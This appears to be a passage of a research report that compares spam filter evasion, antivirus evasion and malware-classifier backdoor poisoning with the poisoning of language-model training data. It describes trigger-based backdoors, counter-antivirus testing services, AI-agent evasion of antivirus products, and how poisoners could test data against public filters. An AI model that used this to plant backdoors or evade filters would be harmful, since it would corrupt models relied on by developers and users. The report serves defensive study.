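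Graham's evidence came from one inbox. In a month with about 1,750 spam emails, four got through. The filter had wrongly blocked five of about 7,740 legitimate emails since Graham began using it. However, Graham acknowledged that spammers hadn't yet made a serious effort to fool statistical filters. Two of the four spam emails got through because they used words common in Graham's mail. Graham also had trouble blocking offers of programming services, which resembled a programmer's normal correspondence. A spammer who knows somebody's profession can therefore guess some of the words that person's filter associates with legitimate email.

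Two other experiments indirectly support the idea that variety helps. The words from news articles that worked well against Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter were much less effective against their maximum entropy filter. Graham-Cumming also describes a test by Wittel and Wu in which 50 common English words got spam past SpamBayes but not past another statistical filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that the test emails lacked most of their headers, which real filters use. Both experiments compared filters that used different methods, so they don't show how much protection comes from training one method on different people's mail.

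A personal filter may also be easier to poison than a shared one. If a filter learns from 1,000 emails, ten attack emails make up about 1% of its training data, but an attacker would need about 5,000 to reach the same share of a shared filter's 500,000. However, poisoning one person's filter leaves everyone else's unharmed. Developers of language models face a similar choice between using the same published quality classifier as everyone else and training their own on different examples.

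### Signals that are costly to fake

Spammers can easily change an email's words, so defenders also check features that are harder to change. Graham compared his own statistical filter with one by Pantel and Lin. Theirs ignored headers, caught 92% of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16% of legitimate email. His used headers, caught 99.5% of spam and wrongly blocked less than 0.03% of legitimate email. Graham thought the headers were probably the main reason his filter did better, but the two differed in several other ways, and Pantel and Lin had trained theirs on only 626 emails.

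However, spammers can put false information in headers. Sender authentication makes it harder to fake the sender's domain, because the receiving server can check whether an email really came from that domain. In one version, the domain's owner publishes a cryptographic key, and the sending server signs each email with a matching secret key. Because other people can no longer easily send mail in the domain's name, a provider can keep a record of each domain's behaviour. Spammers can still register domains and sign their own mail, so a valid signature doesn't show that the sender is honest.

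A record of past behaviour is useful only if a bad sender can't easily start again under a new identity. Graham observed that spammers expected internet providers to close their accounts and kept new ones ready. Blacklists of mail servers never covered more than about half of the servers that sent spam, and they also blocked innocent people who used the same internet provider as a spammer.

Gmail combines a reputation system with several classifiers that examine the message. Bursztein argues that this combination makes evasion harder, and rewriting an email does not improve its sender's reputation.

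Attackers can still pay to get past such systems, as they can with expired web domains. According to Bursztein, limits on how much each account or internet address can do have led to a busy black market in both, including the addresses of hijacked computers. The limits make attacks more expensive, which matters most to spammers who need to send millions of emails. The expense would matter much less to someone who needed to place only 250 documents.

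## What malware detection showed

Antivirus products filter the programs that a computer may run. Unlike Gmail's spam filter, they are for sale, so a malware author can buy one, install it on a spare computer and test a file against it as often as necessary. Vendors rarely publish how their products work, so malware shows what attackers do when they can see a filter's decisions but not its rules.

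Early antivirus products compared files with a database of known malware, and malware writers got past them by changing each file slightly. According to *PhantomCall* (2026), classifiers that learn from examples have become a central part of these products over the past decade. These classifiers compute a score from a file's features, such as its size and the functions it calls, and flag the file if the score reaches a threshold.

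### Testing in private

Testing malware against antivirus products is risky for its author, because many products automatically send suspicious files to the vendor, which can then write a rule to detect them. VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with many antivirus products at once, stores every file, according to heise online's *Operation Endgame*. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Mutate to Bypass* that products started to detect new malware much sooner if someone had uploaded it to VirusTotal.

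Underground counter-antivirus services sell the same check without the risk. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, Scan4you operated from at least 2009 until 2016, had thousands of users and promised not to share their files with the antivirus industry. One customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from US shops. The developer of Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers, connected it directly to Scan4you.

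The service was less private than its customers believed. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* explains that Scan4you ran the company's antivirus product with file reporting switched off. But Scan4you also looked up the reputation of web addresses, and those queries went to Trend Micro's servers. Malware authors usually checked their addresses just before a new campaign, so Trend Micro could often block an address before anyone used it.

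In May 2025, Dutch, US and Finnish authorities shut down AVCheck, one of the largest services of this kind. According to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, criminals use these services before an attack to check whether virus scanners will detect their files. The police also created a fake login page to warn AVCheck's users.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that investigators bought services from the sites undercover, then seized four web domains on 27 May. They also found email addresses and other data that connected the sites to ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment. Some of the sites sold crypting, which disguises malware to make it harder for antivirus programs to detect. A customer could therefore disguise a file, test it, and disguise it again if it was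 detected.

The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used the sites for more than a decade and that crypting services cost between $15 and $1,000. Dutch prosecutors announced the arrest of AVCheck's suspected operator in January 2026, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026).

These cases are direct evidence that attackers adapt to filters whose workings are secret. They needed only the products' decisions, and enough attackers paid for those decisions to keep several services in business for years. The official statements don't include an estimate of how much the testing improved a malware author's chances of avoiding detection. Closing a service may help, since Trend Micro saw no significant growth in checks at Scan4you's main rival after Scan4you went offline in 2017. But Trend Micro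 could count only lookups of web addresses and similar data, and former customers may have set up their own test computers.

### The Cylance bypass

A vendor whose learned detector runs on customers' computers has to put a copy of the model there. In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber described studying the copy in Cylance's antivirus product. They reported that adding the same harmless text to malicious files made the product accept all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The attack resembles adding good words to spam, except that the same addition worked on almost every file.

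The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of about 85% for the bypass, while Cylance's own tests found 50%. Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July and began installing a fix on customers' computers three days later. In September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it could not check the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the particular text the researchers had used, but thought the model's remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room for similar tricks.

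### Poisoning through shared files

Antivirus companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a good classifier, and they get many of them from platforms where anyone can submit a program. These platforms label each file by running several antivirus products on it. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studied what a poisoner could do through such a platform.

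Unable to choose the labels, the poisoner gives a set of harmless programs the same combination of feature values and submits them to the platform, which correctly labels them harmless. A classifier trained on these files learns to associate the combination with harmless software. The poisoner later gives malware the same combination, which acts as a backdoor trigger.

The researchers tested the attack on EMBER, a public data set that describes each Windows program by 2,351 features. They used 6,000 poisoned files, equal to 1% of the 600,000 labelled files in its training set. When the poisoner could set any feature freely, a trigger of eight features left the classifier catching less than 3% of the malware it had caught before the attack. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so the company would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

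The poisoner has much less freedom in real files. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that their tool could change in arbitrary Windows programs. The table shows what a poisoner limited to those features achieved against one classifier, first with a trigger designed for strength and then with one designed to resemble common harmless programs. Severi's team tried three filters on the poisoned training data: a search for dense clusters, Spectral Signatures, and an isolation forest, which looks for files that are easy to separate from the rest.

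| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned files removed (of 6,000) | Genuine harmless files removed | Malware with the trigger caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | None | 0 | 0 | 55.8% |
| Strong | Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 70.6% |
| Strong | Spectral Signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 66.8% |
| Strong | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 99.2% |
| Stealthy | None | 0 | 0 | 83.2% |
| Stealthy | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 84.3% |
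| Stealthy | Spectral Signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 79.3% |
| Stealthy | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83.7% |

When the researchers reduced the data to the 32 most important features, the isolation forest removed all the poison with the strong trigger, along with about 4% of the genuine harmless files. With all the features, it found about 1% of the poison.

No filter removed more than 27% of the poisoned files with the stealthy trigger. But that trigger was weak, since the classifier still caught 83% of the malware carrying it. A neural network trained on the same data caught 85%, and filtering with Spectral Signatures raised this to 97%, though it removed only 904 of the poisoned files. A filter can evidently undo much of a weak attack without finding most of the poisoned files.

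Keeping the classifier secret would not have prevented the attack. In another test, the poisoner could change only the 17 features and had to design the trigger on a different classifier from the victim's. The two victim classifiers caught 55% and 57% of the malware with the trigger. The poisoner did know which features the victim's classifier used, and a company could try to hide those.

### Evasion in 2026

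Recent attacks search automatically for changes that get malware past a detector. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program by trial and error to choose how to alter Android malware and when to test the result. The program received only the detector's decision to accept or reject each file. It succeeded in 78.8% of attempts on average across seven research detectors. The attack in *PhantomCall* works on Windows malware and also uses the detector's score. Its best version succeeded 85% to 100% of the time against three research detectors, and against two of them a single change was usually enough.

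Malware that evades a research detector can also evade commercial products. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) used a research model to alter Windows malware. When the researchers submitted altered files to VirusTotal, 54.5% fewer products flagged them on average.

Yuan and colleagues attacked commercial products directly, using a team of AI agents that combined published techniques and learned from each product's responses. They tested seven products with three kinds of malicious code, with 30 runs for each pair and up to five refinements per run. Success rates ranged from 13% to 90%, and successful runs took between one and ten minutes on average. Two small open models, each with eight billion parameters, did nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 against some products but never got past two of the others.

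Retraining a detector on altered malware makes it harder to evade, but how much harder depends on the alterations used. McFadden and colleagues retrained detectors on the output of their own attack, which cut the attack's success rate to below 17% even for attackers with full access to the detector. Retraining on an older attack instead left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The protection also weakened when attackers could make kinds of changes that the defender hadn't used in retraining.

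In *PhantomCall*'s tests, retraining reduced the attack's success rate to between 26% and 83%, depending on the detector. Simple checks of a program's structure caught every altered file but also flagged 9.5% to 17.4% of harmless programs.

### Altered malware has to run

A malware author can change a file only in ways that keep it working. A detector uses numbers computed from the file, and there may be no working program with the numbers the attacker wants. Removing a feature is especially risky. Malware that encrypts a victim's files needs encryption code, so its author can add harmless code around it but can't simply delete it. Attackers therefore mostly add things, and a defender can concentrate on features that malware needs.

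Many malware files stop working after attackers add a trigger. In Severi and colleagues' tests, only 61% to 66% of the malware that had successfully received the trigger kept its malicious behaviour. The more recent method in *PhantomCall* preserved it in 86% to 97% of the files tested, so this problem has limited attackers less as their tools have improved.

McFadden and colleagues list four conditions for a realistic attack on a malware detector. The attacker must be able to make the change in practice, the malware must still work, the file must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any processing before the file reaches the detector. Versions of all four apply to poisoned text, but the first is much easier to meet because a poisoner can replace any word on their own page without breaking it.

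The third condition matters little when nobody reads the pages. Graf and colleagues found that the fourth can matter a great deal if the developer has a language model rewrite the pages.

Poison must change the trained model to work, and this can limit a poisoner as much as the need for code that runs limits a malware author. For example, the changes that hid the BadCLIP++ backdoor from TraceGuard also made it much weaker. Other kinds of poison are less constrained. A planted claim can take any wording that keeps its meaning, and the Phantom Transfer data sets promoted their targets without recognisably mentioning them.

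Poisoners also find it harder than malware authors to check whether a change has ruined their work. A malware author can run the altered file and see the result within minutes, but a poisoner has to train a model on the altered text, and a small test model may not respond the same way as the developer's much larger one.

### How far the comparison reaches

The shared platforms that Severi and colleagues studied are the closest of these cases to a web crawl, because outsiders supply training items that a company can't check by hand. Spam and ordinary malware differ from training data in ways that sometimes help the developer and sometimes the poisoner.

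| Question | Spam | Malware | Training data | Whom the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast is feedback? | As fast as test emails arrive | Minutes | Months for a private filter, minutes for a public one | The developer, if the filter is private |
| How many successes does the attacker need? | Often millions | Sometimes one | About 250 for a simple backdoor, far more for general damage | The poisoner compared with spam, the developer compared with malware |
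| Can the defender correct a miss? | Yes, for later copies | Yes, for later victims | Only by retraining or repairing the model | The poisoner |
| Who pays for false positives? | The recipient | The user whose program stops working | The developer, in lost text | The developer |
| Does the defender see the harm? | Usually | Often | Rarely | The poisoner |

The agents that attacked commercial antivirus products could refine a file five times in one short run. A poisoner who saw results only through two data releases a year would need two and a half years to do the same. Publishing the filter removes this delay. Poisoners can then test their data without sending a copy to any vendor or relying on a service that police could shut down, which leaves them better placed than AVCheck's customers were. Nobody could sell tests against a private filter unless it leaked, because language model developers,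 unlike antivirus vendors, never have to give customers a copy of the filter.

Yuan and colleagues point out that one piece of malware that gets through can open a whole company's network to an attacker. At their lowest success rate, 13.3%, an attacker needs seven or eight runs on average to succeed once. A poisoner whose pages survive at the same rate has to place about 1,900 pages to get 250 through. The data developer can therefore tolerate missing some items, whereas an antivirus vendor ideally misses none. But 1,900 pages is a small job for an automated writer, and spammers need to get far more emails through than that.

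Antivirus vendors can respond quickly to a missed detection, as Cylance did within three days, but an update can't recover what malware has already stolen. The correction is also often partial. When Yuan and colleagues retested their successful files after a month, the average evasion rate across the seven products had fallen only from 61% to 53%.

Deleting a poisoned page from the data set doesn't undo its effect on a language model already trained on it. Retraining a large model is expensive, and the developer can't withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. However, developers have more time to catch poisoned data before training. Antivirus software has to classify a file before the user runs it, whereas a developer can keep a crawl for months and filter it again as better methods appear.

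False positives limit antivirus products more than data filters. *PhantomCall* set the detectors it tested to flag 0.1% or 1% of harmless programs, because users won't accept a product that often blocks their software. Structural checks that flag 9.5% or more would be unusable by that standard. By contrast, the best filter in *DataComp-LM* discarded 90% of the documents it scored, and the people who wrote them had no reason to notice. Developers filtering training data can therefore use stricter and less precise filters, at least for subjects with plenty of text. On a rare subject, losing 17% of the genuine pages could do more harm than the poison would.

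The greatest disadvantage for a language-model developer is that poisoning can go unnoticed. Email users report spam, ransomware victims find their files locked, and antivirus products send vendors records of suspicious behaviour. Defenders can use the attacks they missed as labelled examples for retraining, which worked well in Lowd and Meek's spam experiment. A language-model developer may never get such examples, because even a planted preference that users notice can look like an ordinary opinion.

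McFadden and colleagues' experiment suggests a substitute. They retrained their detectors on attacks they had generated themselves, and a developer of language models could likewise write poison that passes its own filter, then retrain the filter to catch it. However, the retrained detectors were less effective against changes the defender hadn't thought to include.
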